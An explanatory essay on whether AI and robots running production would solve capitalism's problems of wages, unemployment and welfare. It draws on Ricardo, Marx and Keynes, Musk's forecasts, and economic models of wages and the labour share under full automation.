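# Would AI that runs production and management end capitalism's labour and welfare problems?

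## What is the claim, and which problems is it about?

Some people, many of them in the technology industry, claim that artificial intelligence (AI) that runs production and management would make capitalism's labour and welfare problems disappear. Capitalism is an economic system in which private owners hold the factories, land, software and other means of production, and hire people to work with them for a wage. Its long-standing problems include jobs that pay too little to live on, unemployment caused by recessions and new machines, disputes between employers and staff over hours and over who decides how the work gets done, and poverty among people who cannot hold a job. Supporters of the claim reason that once AI and robots make the goods and run the companies, firms will have no staff to underpay, dismiss or quarrel with, and there will be plenty for everyone.

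It is a chain of five steps.

1. Machines become able to do the work of production.
2. Firms therefore no longer need to employ workers, or to pay them enough to live on.
3. AI takes over management as well: planning, buying, pricing, deciding what to make.
4. With no employees left, the conflict between employers and workers ends.
5. Output grows so large that it meets everyone's needs.

Taken to the limit, having machines do the work and AI do the management means full automation, where machines can do every task that people now do for pay, including physical work. Whether and when that happens is a question about technology. If it does, and the machines cost less than people, firms would not need workers, and without employees there would be no pay disputes. This part of the argument holds up fairly well. The weak step is the last one, that abundance would meet everyone's needs. For that,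 there must be enough goods and everyone must be able to get them, and the earlier steps have no bearing on who can get them.

### How wages share out income today

Economists divide what goes into production into labour, which is human work, and capital, which is everything else productive, such as machines, buildings, software and data centres. Capital also includes financial claims on these things, such as shares. People who own a lot of capital can live on what it earns, but at present most people own little, so they live mainly on wages.

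A small bakery shows how the market sets the price of that time. Its ovens are already in place, and each loaf brings in £1 after the cost of flour and power. One baker makes 100 loaves a day. A second raises the total to 180, a third to 240 and a fourth to 280. Each adds less than the one before because the bakers get in each other's way around the same ovens. An input's marginal product is the extra output from one more unit of it. The third baker's marginal product is 60 loaves, worth £60 a day, and the fourth's is 40 loaves, worth £40. If bakers cost £60 a day, the owner hires three. All three earn £60, even though the first added more, because the owner would lose only £60 a day by doing without any one of them.

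Of the day's £240, £180 goes to the bakers and £60 to the owner of the ovens. The labour share, the part of income that pays for work, is 75 per cent, and the capital share is 25 per cent. For whole countries, the labour share is usually between a half and two thirds. Actual wages differ from the textbook figure because of unions, minimum wages and employers with few rivals, but what a worker can earn still depends on what an employer would lose without that worker.

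Wages also support people who do no paid work. Children live on their parents' earnings, and much of what states pay pensioners and the sick comes from taxes and contributions on earnings.

### The employer's problem and the worker's problem

If a machine now does all the bakery's baking for £30 a day, the owner's daily income rises from £60 to £210. The owner no longer has to pay wages or sick pay, draw up a rota or argue about Sunday shifts. But three households have lost the £180 a day that was their entire income. The bakery still makes 240 loaves every morning, but the machine doesn't determine whether the former bakers can afford one.

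Ending an employer's cost of paying and feeding workers does not by itself solve the workers' problem, which is that they have no income without a job. In the economy so far, the three bakers would probably find other jobs, which is why two centuries of mechanised baking did not leave most people without bread. Under full automation, any other employer they turned to could use a machine as well.

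In a world without jobs, conflict over hours and control would end, because it depends on employment. Low pay would end only in the sense that people might not be paid at all. Unemployment would only partly end, because nobody would be called unemployed but people would still lack the income that a job provides.

Poverty among people who cannot work is the most telling case, because firms already neither employ nor need them. What they live on depends on family, savings and the state, and it varies enormously between countries. Full automation would put healthy adults in much the same position. Anyone who thinks people would be comfortable simply because firms no longer needed them has to explain why this has not been enough for people who cannot work.

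### Earlier versions of the idea

For most of capitalism's history, employers so plainly needed workers that writers treated this need as the foundation of wealth. In *Capital* (1867), Karl Marx quotes John Bellers, who in 1696 imagined a man with a hundred thousand acres, as many pounds and as many cattle, but no labourer, and asked "what would the rich man be, but a labourer?" Full automation would, for the first time, let such a man stay rich without workers.

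The economist David Ricardo anticipated part of this. He had long believed that labour-saving machines were good for every class, since displaced workers would find new jobs and everyone would enjoy lower prices. In 1821 he retracted that view in a new chapter in the third edition of *On The Principles of Political Economy and Taxation*, writing that replacing people with machines "is often very injurious to the interests of the class of labourers".

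Ricardo illustrates his argument with an example. A capitalist owns £20,000, of which £7,000 is in buildings and tools and £13,000 is in food and other necessaries, which support the workers for a year. The workers produce goods worth £15,000, enough to replace the £13,000 and leave £2,000 in profit. One year he sets half of them to building a machine, and ends the year with a machine worth £7,500 and only £7,500 of food and necessaries. He takes his usual £2,000 and has £5,500 left to hire with. From then on, the machine and the smaller workforce need to produce only £7,500 a year to cover wages and his profit. His profit is unchanged, but the fund that supports workers has fallen by more than half, from £13,000 to £5,500. Ricardo asked "of what importance is it to the capitalist" whether his total income is £3,000 or £15,000, as long as his net income doesn't fall.

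That is the bakery again, with the employer's problem solved and the workers' problem made worse by the same act. The new chapter alarmed Ricardo's ally J. R. McCulloch. The notes to *The Works and Correspondence of David Ricardo, Vol. 1* quote a letter of June 1821 in which McCulloch complained that, if Ricardo was right, "the laws against the Luddites are a disgrace to the Statute book". (The Luddites were English textile workers who had smashed machinery in the previous decade.)

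Ricardo did not conclude that machinery should be discouraged. He pointed out that inventions arrive gradually, and that cheaper goods let owners save and invest more and in time hire more people. Owners who spent their profits on servants would also employ more people than owners who spent them on furniture. And a country that rejected machinery would drive capital abroad, where it would create no demand for labour at home. Capital kept at home would always create some, because "machinery cannot be worked without the assistance of men". Much of his reassurance depends on that last remark, which would no longer be true under full automation.

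Marx argued in *Capital* that displaced workers serve a function for employers. In his account, as firms grow, they spend a smaller share of their capital on wages and a larger share on machines and materials. If the share for wages drops from a half to an eighth, total capital has to quadruple to employ as much labour as before. The workers left over form an "industrial reserve army". Their competition for jobs holds down wages and forces employed workers to accept overwork, which in turn keeps others out of work. Employers can hire from this reserve when trade revives. So for Marx, the unemployed are poor partly because employers still want workers at low wages.

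Without that demand for labour, a reserve of unemployed workers would no longer help anyone's profits, because nobody would ever hire from it. Marx did not expect capitalism to get that far, in part because he thought profit needs living labour. In *What is the Future of Work in the Generative AI Era?*, Liu (2025) compares Marx with Ricardo and finds that Ricardo took lasting technological unemployment more seriously. On Liu's reading of Marx, displaced and hungry people work for such low wages that employers lose much of the incentive to buy robots. That may well describe a long transition, but it would no longer hold once machines cost less than a person needs to stay alive.

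Marx described something close to full automation in notebooks of 1857–58 that he never published. In the passage on machines, which MR Online (2019) reproduces, the worker no longer makes things but stands beside the process as its "watchman and regulator", and wealth comes to depend on science and technology more than on hours worked. Society could then cut necessary labour to a minimum and leave everyone time for art, science and their own development. This is close to the claim, but Marx added a condition. He argued that capital creates spare time and then tends to turn it back into extra work for the owner's benefit. Free time for all would therefore require a change in who owns the product: "the mass of workers must themselves appropriate their own surplus labour", meaning the work they do beyond what supports them.

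In *Economic Possibilities for our Grandchildren* (1930), the British economist John Maynard Keynes predicted a similar future without the revolution. Writing during the slump, he blamed "technological unemployment", which arises when people find ways to save labour faster than they find new uses for it. He thought this was "only a temporary phase of maladjustment". He predicted that in a hundred years, given no major wars and no great rise in population, living standards in advanced countries would be four to eight times higher and the struggle for subsistence would be over or nearly so. People would still want a little work to feel content, so they would share out what remained in "three-hour shifts or a fifteen-hour week".

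Average incomes in Britain and the United States have risen by roughly the multiple Keynes forecast, but working hours have not fallen as he expected. The normal full-time week in rich countries is still about 35 to 40 hours, more than twice his figure. In Project Syndicate's *Economic Possibilities for Our Overworked Grandchildren*, the economist Kaushik Basu judged the forecast "far off the mark". Part of the explanation is probably that, as Keynes's own essay allows, the desire to be better off than one's neighbours may have no limit.

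Keynes's forecast also leaves out distribution almost entirely. He supposed that "we are all of us, on the average, eight times better off", but an average can rise eightfold while many people gain nothing. Sharing the work would have partly solved this, because everyone working a fifteen-hour week would earn a wage. If there were no work left to share, income would have to be distributed another way.

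### Musk's forecast

Among public figures today, Elon Musk, who heads the carmaker Tesla and the rocket company SpaceX, comes closest to making the whole claim. In November 2025 he told an investment forum in Washington that "work will be optional" in 10 to 20 years, Fortune (2026) reported. He said people would work because they enjoy it, as some grow vegetables they could buy in a shop. He was vague about the date, adding "I don't know what long term is", according to Fox Business' *Elon Musk predicts work will be 'optional' in coming decades*.

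By September 2026 Musk was describing robots that would look after children, teach, care for elderly parents and produce more than people could consume, so that money might stop mattering. Fore (2026), in *Elon Musk says money might ‘not even matter’ in the future*, notes that he has been making such predictions for years and has kept pushing back the timeline. His most recent prediction instead moved the date earlier. Gioino (2026), in *Meet Elon Musk's AI version of universal basic income*, reports that in December 2026 he promised "universal epic income" within five to ten years. Tesla had begun early production of Optimus, the humanoid robot the promise depends on, only that October.

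Musk does not always make the same forecast. Hilotin (2026), in *Elon Musk*, reports that at the White House on 29 September 2026 Musk played down fears of mass unemployment by saying that "jobs have always changed". He gave the example of the buildings full of human calculators that a laptop and a spreadsheet have replaced. On that view, people move on to other jobs, as Ricardo's critics expected. The claim depends on his other forecast, that nobody will need a job.

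Musk argues for that story by going straight from what machines can make to what people will have. "If you had such advanced technology, people wouldn't be living in poverty," he said in the December interview. As support, he noted that despite his wealth he cannot buy a better phone than anyone else. Mass production does narrow some gaps between rich and poor, but people buy those phones largely with their wages.

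The interviewer, Tim Pool, asked where the average person would get the buying power. Musk replied that people could rent the robots and would need no capital, so long as the robots earned more than the rent. A driver might run twenty self-driving cars, for instance, and earn twenty times as much. But if every driver did that, twenty times as many cars would be competing for the same passengers. Competition for the robots would also tend to push the rent up towards what they can earn, since a company that owns them has little reason to charge much less.

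Other heads of AI companies who expect machines to displace workers do not rely on this step. Dario Amodei, who runs Anthropic, wrote in 2026 that if AI permanently lowers the demand for labour on a large scale, governments will probably have to provide "long-term income support for a significant fraction of the labor force" (quoted in Knight 2026, *Basic Income is proposed by several AI leaders*). He suggested paying for it with taxes on the relevant companies or on capital gains.

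## If machines could do every job, what would human work pay?

Amodei's case for long-term income support rests on the expectation that wages would fall a long way. They may well fall that far, but full automation alone wouldn't guarantee it. Human work would still be worth whatever it costs to have a machine do the same thing, so wages would depend on how much the machines cost. The machine in the bakery cost £30 a day and did the work of three people, who could have kept their jobs by working for £30 between them, or £10 each. If other firms wanted that machine for something more profitable than bread, its rent might be £300 a day, and employing the bakers would be much cheaper.

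### What it costs to replace a person

The Yale economist Pascual Restrepo (2025), in *We Won't be Missed*, models an economy that has AGI and keeps adding compute. Output comes from many types of work, such as driving, nursing and bookkeeping. People can do each type, and so can computers, but the amount of compute needed to replace one person varies from type to type. For each type of work:

work done = people doing it + (compute assigned to it ÷ compute needed to replace one person)

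The model covers physical work because Restrepo counts energy as part of compute and assumes that computers can control whatever machinery a job needs. Its two premises are that every type of work can eventually be done with a finite amount of compute, however large, and that total compute grows without limit. At any given moment, though, compute is limited, and using it for one job means not using it for another.

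Restrepo calls a type of work a bottleneck if output cannot keep growing unless people or machines do more and more of it, or its price rises without limit. Producing food and energy, moving goods and doing science are likely examples. Supplementary work can stay at a fixed quantity while the rest of the economy grows. Restrepo suggests crafts, hospitality and perhaps academic economics as examples.

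Machines eventually take on all the bottleneck work. If only people drove lorries and compute did everything else, the limited number of drivers would keep deliveries flat while factories turned out more and more goods. Each extra delivery would become more valuable until it was worth using compute for driving, however much compute it took to replace a driver. The same reasoning applies to every other bottleneck. People might carry on driving, but growth would no longer depend on them.

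From then on, a worker is equivalent to a certain quantity of compute, so the two can simply be added:

Y = A × (Q + H)

Y is output, Q is total compute, H is the compute it would take to replace everyone's work, and A is the output from one extra unit of compute. Supplementary work that people reserve for themselves adds a further, limited term. Many standard models of today's economy multiply labour and machines, so more machines make each worker more valuable, but this model only adds them.

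Suppose one unit of compute can replace a bookkeeper, and an extra unit anywhere in the economy adds £100 a day to output. The bookkeeper then earns £100 a day. If she asked for £120, her employer would rent the compute instead. If she earned £80, another firm could gain by hiring her in place of compute and using that compute elsewhere. People who do supplementary work that firms have not automated earn less than it would cost to replace them, since otherwise firms would automate that work too.

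A general improvement in software does not lower the bookkeeper's wage. If every type of work needed half as much compute, each unit of compute would produce twice as much, so her wage would still be £100. Her wage falls if computers improve at bookkeeping faster than at everything else.

More compute doesn't raise her wage either. With one bookkeeper and nine units of compute, output is £1,000 a day and she earns £100, a tenth of it. With 999 units, output is £100,000 and she still earns £100, or 0.1%. If compute also does research, wages grow in Restrepo's model, because better technology raises the output of both people and compute. But output grows faster than wages because the amount of compute is also growing, so the labour share goes to zero in both cases.

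### How fast the labour share could fall

In this model the labour share cannot be higher than H ÷ (Q + H), the human share of all the compute in the economy. Restrepo cites estimates that a human brain performs between 10¹⁶ and 10¹⁸ operations per second. If replacing a person takes as much compute as a brain provides, H for 8 billion people is 8 × 10²⁷ operations per second at the higher figure. The table shows the ceiling on the labour share for three amounts of total compute.

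| Total compute, operations per second | Ceiling at 10¹⁸ per person | Ceiling at 10¹⁶ per person |
|---|---|---|
| 10²¹ | about 100% | about 100% |
| 10²⁸ | 44% | 0.8% |
| 10³⁰ | 0.8% | 0.008% |

The first row is roughly where the world stood in 2023. All its computers together matched between 1,000 and 100,000 brains, so the ceiling had no effect. Compute would have to double about 23 times to reach 10²⁸ and about 30 times to reach 10³⁰. If it doubled every two years, that would take about 46 and 60 years. Restrepo cites an estimate that compute could one day reach 10⁵⁴, at which point the labour share would be too small to measure.

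But the brain is only a rough guide to how much compute a job needs. Software may need much less compute than a brain to do a clerk's job, or much more to do a plumber's. If most jobs turn out to need little compute, the labour share could collapse decades earlier than in the first column.

### Why Restrepo thinks workers would not lose

Pay can rise while labour's share falls, as long as output grows quickly enough. Restrepo argues that workers as a group could not end up with lower wages than they had before AGI. If 1 per cent of them withdrew to a zone without AI and went back to the old methods, they would produce 1 per cent of what the whole workforce used to produce. A competitive economy already puts people where they add most to output, so these workers must add at least that much in their current jobs, and competitive firms pay people what they add.

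Restrepo compares full automation with an economy in which compute does no work at all, but workers today are already a long way into automation. His discussants, Thompson, Lashkari and Maghzian (2025), in *Discussion*, think it unclear whether workers would benefit from moving from today's partial automation to full automation. They cite research showing that wages have fallen in the past when machines took over mainly the most expert parts of people's jobs. They also doubt that firms would keep paying workers what they add to output if the owners of AI gained overwhelming political power.

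The zone also needs fields, building materials and fuel, and it would have to compete for them with an AI economy that can pay more. Restrepo accepts that the argument fails if such resources are scarce. He answers that AGI would help to expand the supply of land and energy, and that wages and land rents taken together would rise anyway, because people own the land just as they own their labour. But that is true only of people as a whole, since a tenant whose wage falls while the rent rises gets none of the income from land.

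Thompson and colleagues also raise the scarcity problem, with rare earth minerals as their example. Restrepo's model has constant returns to scale, so doubling both people and compute always doubles output. This could fail if minerals are in fixed supply. It could also fail because people change what they buy as they get richer, and may have enough of some things.

Their remaining objections are about timing. The model assumes that compute will keep growing, but the yearly improvement in microprocessor performance fell from 52 per cent in 1994–2003 to 4 per cent in 2015–2018. Firms also need machines to be cheaper than people, as well as capable. Thompson and colleagues cite an analysis of tasks that computer vision could already do, which estimated that employing people would stay cheaper for decades even if automation costs halved every year.

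Another of their examples is out of date. In 2025 they suggested that a gap like the one on ARC-AGI-2, a test of reasoning with unfamiliar rules, could greatly postpone AGI. The best AI then scored 16 per cent, against an average of 62 per cent for people. By November 2026 OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra had scored 95.8 per cent, according to the test's organisers, whom Zvi Mowshowitz (2026) quotes in *Astra 6.2's Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb*. That shows how quickly software can improve, but not how much compute there will be or what it will cost.

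### When land runs short

The case for much lower wages starts from the resources that Restrepo sets aside. Matthew Barnett's *AGI could drive wages below subsistence level* (2025) treats AGI as an enormous addition to the workforce. Ordinarily, when more workers share the same tools and land, each one adds less, as the fourth baker added less than the third. Investment can supply more tools, but not more land or more of anything else that is essential and fixed in supply.

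Barnett uses a standard formula for output, which multiplies technology, labour, capital and land together, each of the last three raised to a power. If the powers are 0.6 for labour, 0.3 for capital and 0.1 for land, then:

output = technology × labour^0.6 × capital^0.3 × land^0.1

Each power is also the share of income that goes to that input. If output starts at 100, workers get 60, owners of capital 30 and landowners 10. If AI then raises the workforce a thousandfold, capital grows to match, and land and technology stay the same, output rises by a factor of 1,000^0.9, or about 500. With 1,000 times as many workers, output per worker falls by about half, and so does the wage.

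The original human workers now get about 30 of the total 50,000. Landowners get about 5,000, and the rest goes to whoever owns the AI workers and the other capital. On average, the economy produces enough goods for each person.

A wage that halves while the economy grows 500-fold is falling slowly. Another thousandfold increase in workers and capital would take it to a quarter of its starting level, and technology that doubled output each time would cancel the fall. But if the number of workers grew a thousandfold and capital stayed the same, the wage would fall by 94 per cent. Barnett thinks something like that could happen early on, because it is easier to make more chips than to build more railways. AGI could also speed up building and research, though, so he thinks wages may well hold up or rise for many years.

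He is pessimistic about the long run because technology has limits. If productivity grew by just 1 per cent a year for 30,000 years, output per unit of input would multiply by about 10¹²⁹, more than the number of atoms in the observable universe. Innovation therefore has to slow at some point, and after that every additional AI worker lowers wages.

For most of history, growing populations on limited land kept farm workers' wages near subsistence. If wages fell below what a person needed to live, people died, labour became scarcer and wages recovered. Full automation would prevent that recovery, because the workforce would no longer shrink when people could not feed themselves. Wages could then fall as far as the cost of running an AI worker, which Barnett expects to be lower than the cost of keeping a person alive.

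Barnett guesses that there is about a 1 in 3 chance that human wages will fall below subsistence within 20 years, and a 2 in 3 chance within 100. He stresses that these odds are about wages, not living standards, since people might live well on dividends, state support or charity. Other people who have thought about the same models give different odds. On the economics podcast Empiricrafting, after a discussion of Restrepo's paper, one of the two hosts put the chance that real wages will be higher a century after AGI at 71 per cent, and the other declined to guess. Nobody can calculate these numbers from the models, and they mostly reflect how scarce each person expects land and energy to become.

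In *The ambiguous effect of full automation on wages* (2025), the economist Philip Trammell explains how the effect depends on the assumptions. If machines substitute perfectly for people and returns to scale are constant, wages stop growing, but adding machines doesn't lower them. If people and machines are even slightly better together than apart, more machines raise wages. The crowding Barnett describes needs decreasing returns, meaning that doubling labour and capital less than doubles output. Trammell considers this force weak for now, because natural resources earn a small share of income. He regards constant returns as a reasonable approximation as long as the economy stays fairly close to where it is today, though a thousandfold expansion would take it well outside that range. Barnett replied in the comments that their conditions were almost identical. They differ largely in how likely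 they think those conditions are.

Trammell also found that wages can fall for a reason unrelated to land. Investors can put capital into tools for people or into machines that work alone. If the machines improve faster than the tools, investors move their money to the machines, and people are left with less and less equipment. Suppose a third of the income from human work goes to capital, and machines that work alone become four times as productive while people's tools and skills stay the same. The amount of equipment worth giving each worker then falls by seven eighths, and the wage halves. To hold the wage steady in this example, technology that helps people would have to improve at half the rate of technology that replaces them.

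*Wages under superintelligence* describes the extreme case, in which AI gets more output from every piece of equipment than a person can. People then cannot afford to rent any equipment, and they earn what they can produce with their bare hands. One commenter objected that people could form communities without AI, as the Amish have partly done. Such communities would be another version of Restrepo's zone, which works for people who have land.

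### Comparative advantage and the horse

Economists who doubt that machines could leave people without work often appeal to comparative advantage. This is the principle that two parties with different relative abilities produce more if they specialise and trade, even when one is better at everything. *Learning more from horse employment history* quotes the economic historian Joel Mokyr and his co-authors, who concluded that "most workers will still have useful tasks to perform" however capable robots become.

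That essay applies the principle to a horse and a tractor. In a day, the horse can plough 1 acre or haul 5 ton-miles (a ton-mile is one ton moved one mile). The tractor can plough 5 acres or haul 50 ton-miles. The tractor is better at both jobs, but it hauls 10 fewer ton-miles for each acre it ploughs, while the horse hauls only 5 fewer. So the horse should plough. Each acre it ploughs frees a fifth of the tractor's day, enough time to haul 10 ton-miles.

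Suppose haulage sells for 10p a ton-mile and the horse hauls ten ton-miles a day. Its day's work is worth £1, and if feed, stabling and care cost 80p, the farmer keeps it. Then more tractors arrive, and the price of haulage drops to 6p. The horse is as strong as before and its comparative advantage in ploughing hasn't changed, but its day's work is now worth 60p, less than the 80p it costs to keep. Comparative advantage determines who should do which job, but the job may still pay too little to live on.

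Barnett makes the same point about people, and it is less disputed than online arguments might suggest. In *What About The Horses?*, Maxwell Tabarrok (2025) argued that AGI would not make human labour worthless. He noted that Barnett and another critic basically accepted this, and said only that labour might be worth less than the cost of staying alive.

The principle does protect people who could support themselves alone, because they can always turn down a bad trade. Someone with a farm and tools loses nothing by having the option to trade with AI. Most people have no farm and would have very little to fall back on without an employer.

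Until about 1900, predictions that machines would put horses out of work kept proving wrong. A horse could pull 50 times as much on a canal as on a road, but cheaper transport increased traffic so much that horse numbers held up. Railways cut the number of daily coaches between Liverpool and Manchester from 29 in 1830 to one by 1833. But people and goods still had to get to and from the stations, and the number of horses working in English transport quadrupled between 1851 and 1901.

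Then the petrol engine replaced horses in nearly every job. England had 3.25 million working horses in 1901 and fewer than 2 million by 1924. The economic historian Gregory Clark, quoted on the web page *Horse-Drawn Carriage, Dublin c1900*, wrote that there was always a wage at which all the horses could have kept working, but it "did not pay for their feed".

Cheaper feed did not save horses, although the price of hay in America halved between 1910 and 1930. Tractors were part of the reason hay got cheaper, because they needed no feed. According to Olmstead and Rhode's *Reshaping the Landscape* (2001), the cropland that fed America's horses and mules peaked at about 93 million acres in 1915. AI might similarly make food cheaper for people, which would make a low wage easier to survive on. But Barnett describes a distant future in which AI takes up so much land that food becomes expensive,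 and the cost of staying alive rises while wages fall.

The economist Brian Albrecht disputes the analogy in *You are not a horse* (Economic Forces, 2026). He accepts that firms would use only AI if it were a perfect substitute for people and had any cost advantage, but he doubts that it will become one. Horses had basically one job, whereas when AI makes one thing cheaper, people spend the savings on something else, and human work would disappear only if nothing anyone bought involved any. How much work remains depends on whether people would still pay for goods because a human provides them. Unlike horses, people can also own things and vote, which may do more to keep them fed than their wages would.

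### Wages on the way there

In Anton Korinek and Suh's model of the approach to full automation, from *Scenarios for the Transition to AGI* (2024), wages can at first rise a great deal instead of falling steadily from now on. They rank tasks by how hard they are for machines. People can do every task, and machines can do those below a certain line, which moves up over time. The tasks complement each other, like the stages of building a house, where more roofs are no use without more walls.

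Suppose there is ten times as much capital as labour, where one unit of capital is the amount that can do one worker's job. When machines can do half the tasks, each of those tasks gets 20 units of capital and each of the others gets 2 units of labour. Labour is scarce, so wages are high. As machines become able to do more tasks, the same capital spreads over more of them while the workers crowd into fewer. Once machines can do 10 out of every 11 tasks, each task gets 11 units of either capital or labour. Labour is no longer scarcer than capital, and from then on a worker earns exactly what a unit of capital earns. In general, with K units of capital and L of labour, this happens once machines can do a fraction K/(K + L) of all tasks.

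In Korinek and Suh's example, which assumes that tasks complement each other strongly, wages rise steeply until machines can do about 80 per cent of tasks. Wages start to fall at around 83 per cent. By the time machines can do 91 per cent of tasks, wages have dropped by about 85 per cent, even though only people can do the remaining tasks.

After the drop, the wage is the same as it would be if machines could do nothing. That helps explain why Restrepo concludes that workers gain from AGI while Korinek and Suh find that wages collapse. Restrepo compares the end of the process with a world before machines, and Korinek and Suh compare it with the peak. People who depend on wages today are somewhere in between, and how much they stand to lose depends on how far their wages have already risen.

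More capital delays the drop. With 100 units of capital per unit of labour, the tipping point is at 99 per cent of tasks, so Korinek and Suh describe wages as the outcome of a race between automation and investment. Restrepo finds much the same. If AI can already do the work and only compute limits automation, total wages rise throughout the transition, though particular groups of workers suffer temporary falls. If compute is plentiful but automation has to wait for AI to gain new abilities, firms automate a job as soon as they can, and pay can drop suddenly. Any group of workers is hit hardest when firms automate the last task it was needed for.

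Korinek and Suh also simulate the arrival of full automation within 20 years and within five. Output grows about ten times as fast as in their business-as-usual scenario, and wages collapse in both full-automation simulations. In another simulation, AI quickly takes over many jobs but leaves a long tail of tasks that machines cannot do. Wages collapse there too, then recover once enough capital has built up. Trammell rejects their estimate of how low wages would settle under perfect substitution, because equally reasonable ways of setting up the calculation can give any answer. His criticism doesn't affect the existence of the tipping point, but it leaves no sound basis for quoting a wage figure beyond it.

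So far, the labour share and wages have often moved in opposite directions. In *Resolving the automation paradox*, David Autor and Kausik (2026) start from the fact that the average wage is the labour share multiplied by output per hour. Automation cuts the share and raises output, so the wage rises if the gain in output outweighs the fall in the share. In the simplest version of their formula, with ten units of capital per hour of work, cutting the labour share from 65 to 43 per cent raises the wage from 1.46 to 1.60. The wage then falls to 1.26 at a share of 20 per cent and to 0.45 at 5 per cent.

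They apply this to twelve rich countries and estimate that the labour share in each is above the level that would maximise wages. They attribute about 16 per cent of the growth in American real wages between 1954 and 2019 to the fall in the labour share. The formula uses the logarithm of capital per hour in dollars or euros, so the estimates could change if capital were counted in thousands of dollars instead. The researchers also assume competitive markets. If the labour share fell because large firms gained the power to overcharge customers or underpay staff, wages would be lower.

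*Automation and Aging in General Equilibrium* (2026) gives the same result as two thresholds for the elasticity of substitution, which measures how readily firms swap workers for AI when their relative cost changes. In that model, more AI lowers the labour share whenever the elasticity is above 1 (gross substitutes), but it lowers the wage only when the elasticity is above about 3. Between those values, more AI gives workers a smaller share of income but higher pay. If AI could replace a person in any task, the elasticity would be infinite, so several decades of rising wages and a falling labour share would be weak evidence about pay under full automation.

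## Would people still pay for work done by humans?

Albrecht's reply to the horse analogy works only if people would pay for human work that a machine could do just as well. They clearly would for some things. Computers have beaten the best chess players for decades, yet people still spend more on watching humans play. Someone who buys a concert ticket would probably feel cheated by a robot band, however well it played. People value these "human-intrinsic" goods partly because a human provides them. Restrepo's supplementary work, which includes some of these goods, becomes a tiny part of the economy. But if machines made everything else so plentiful that nobody wanted more of it, people might spend most of their money on one another's time.

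### How human work could become most of the economy

Trammell, in *Is labor a luxury in the long run?*, illustrates this with a formula for how satisfied a person is:

satisfaction = 10(1 − e^−K) + (1 − e^−L)

K is the quantity of machine-made goods the person consumes, L is the quantity of human services, and e is about 2.718. Each part rises quickly at first and then flattens out. Machine-made goods can contribute at most 10 points and human services at most 1, so people could live well without any human services. Suppose K keeps growing while each person gets one unit of human services, because there are only so many people to provide them.

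People divide their money so that the last pound gives them as much satisfaction whichever way they spend it. Prices are therefore proportional to what one more unit of each thing would add. For human services that is always e^−1, or 0.37. For machine-made goods it is 10e^−K, which is 3.7 when K is 1 and 0.0005 when K is 10. Multiplying these by the quantities gives spending, and from spending the labour share:

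labour share = e^−1 ÷ (e^−1 + 10K × e^−K)

| Machine-made goods per person (K) | Price of human services, in units of machine-made goods | Labour share |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.1 | 9% |
| 5 | 5.5 | 52% |
| 10 | 810 | 99% |

Between the first row and the last, the quantity of machine-made goods rises tenfold, but their price compared with human services falls about 8,000-fold, so people end up spending almost nothing on them, even though nobody has grown fonder of human company. Spending on any good falls as its quantity grows once doubling the quantity cuts the price by more than half.

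Most growth models can't produce this result because they treat everything an economy makes as a single good that can be consumed or turned into machines at a fixed rate. In such a model, the labour share stays high only if making machines still requires people. That is hard to believe under full automation, since few buyers care whether people built the machines that make other machines. A model that separates consumption goods from machines allows robots to build more robots without human help while concerts still need musicians.

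In the models, rich and poor people also usually divide their budgets in the same proportions, which rules out luxuries. In Trammell's example, human services are a luxury. If there are five units of machine-made goods and one unit of human services per person, anyone with less than about 38 per cent of the average budget buys only machine-made goods. A very rich person spends about five sixths of their budget on human services.

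### Why Trammell expects the labour share to fall anyway

Trammell doubts that this would happen in practice, partly because other things would stay scarce as well. Nobody can make more natural beaches or historical artefacts, and patent owners can limit the supply of their products. Any of these could absorb the money that people stopped spending on ordinary goods. Mining accounts for about 1.2 per cent of America's gross domestic product, the value of everything a country produces in a year. Arts, entertainment and recreation account for 1.1 per cent, and wages in that sector for less than 0.6 per cent. Either sector would have to grow enormously to dominate the economy, and their current sizes give no reason to think the arts are more likely to do so than mining.

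Contests could also use an unlimited number of machines. In a war, an army's advantage depends on how many drones it has compared with its enemy. If both sides double their drones, each still gains as much from adding another 10%. Spending on drones then keeps its share of the economy however cheap they get, and if the larger force almost always wins, that share can keep rising. Lawsuits might be different, because beyond a certain point more legal work may not change the verdict.

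Some people also have wants that they will never satisfy. Trammell's example is a philanthropist who wants as many happy minds as possible to exist and can use machines to create artificial ones. Others might pay for ever more years of life, or compete to be the richest person in the world. These people would save more than everyone else and own a growing share of the economy. Once machines can build machines, one such person could in principle push labour's share of income to zero.

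The most damaging objection is probably about time, and it would apply even if human services were free, because an evening spent at the theatre can't be spent on something else. In another version of Trammell's formula, spending all one's time on human services is worth 1 point, and spending it all on machine-made experiences is worth N(1 − e^−K), where N is their quality. If N is 2, people stop wanting any human services as soon as K passes 0.7. If N is below 1, they always prefer the human. In this version, the outcome therefore depends on whether machines can ever make an hour more enjoyable than another person can.

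Some people already prefer taxis without a human driver and pay more for them. Rides in Waymo's driverless cars cost 30 to 40 per cent more than conventional ride-hailing in June 2025. This Life Mag's *Waymo Closes in on Uber and Lyft Prices* (2026) reports that they still cost 12.7 per cent more than Uber and 27.3 per cent more than Lyft in San Francisco in late 2025. Passengers may have paid some of the extra for the novelty.

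A reader of Trammell's essay objected that taxis are too easy an example. The reader wrote that a tantra workshop led by a robot would not be a tantra workshop, and that hardly anyone would choose a future in which they were the only human. That is surely right, but people can have each other's company without paying for it, and friends compete with paid companions for people's time.

Trammell's last argument is that machines would also invent new things to want. An economist in Mongolia in the year 1000 could have reasoned that people would one day have enough horses, cheese and yurts, and would then spend everything on singers. Instead, people came to want cars and telephones. Trammell makes the same point with Coca-Cola. The original drink's share of American soda sales has fallen from over 50 per cent in 1940 to under 20 per cent, even though nobody else can make it, because other companies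 kept inventing new drinks.

### Imas and the relational sector

Alex Imas, an economist at the University of Chicago and Google DeepMind, is more hopeful. In *What will be scarce?*, he expects spending to move towards what he calls the relational sector, where the person is part of what the customer is buying. He includes teachers, nurses, therapists, childcare workers, clergy and much of hospitality. In an interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, he said that ballerinas are the wrong example and suggested doctors instead. A doctor fills in insurance forms and calls drug companies as well as seeing patients. Machines could take over all of these tasks, and doctors would still have paid work if patients would pay more for a human to explain the diagnosis and offer support.

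Imas bases his case on what happened when farming became more productive. About 40 per cent of American workers farmed in 1900, and fewer than 2 per cent do now. Food got cheaper, people could eat only so much, and they spent the savings on other things. Imas cites Comin, Lashkari and Mestieri, who attribute over three quarters of such shifts to people getting richer and wanting different things, and about a quarter to changes in relative prices. Rich households spend especially heavily on restaurants, entertainment and education. Imas accepts that the labour share may fall, but he expects relational work to remain a substantial part of the economy.

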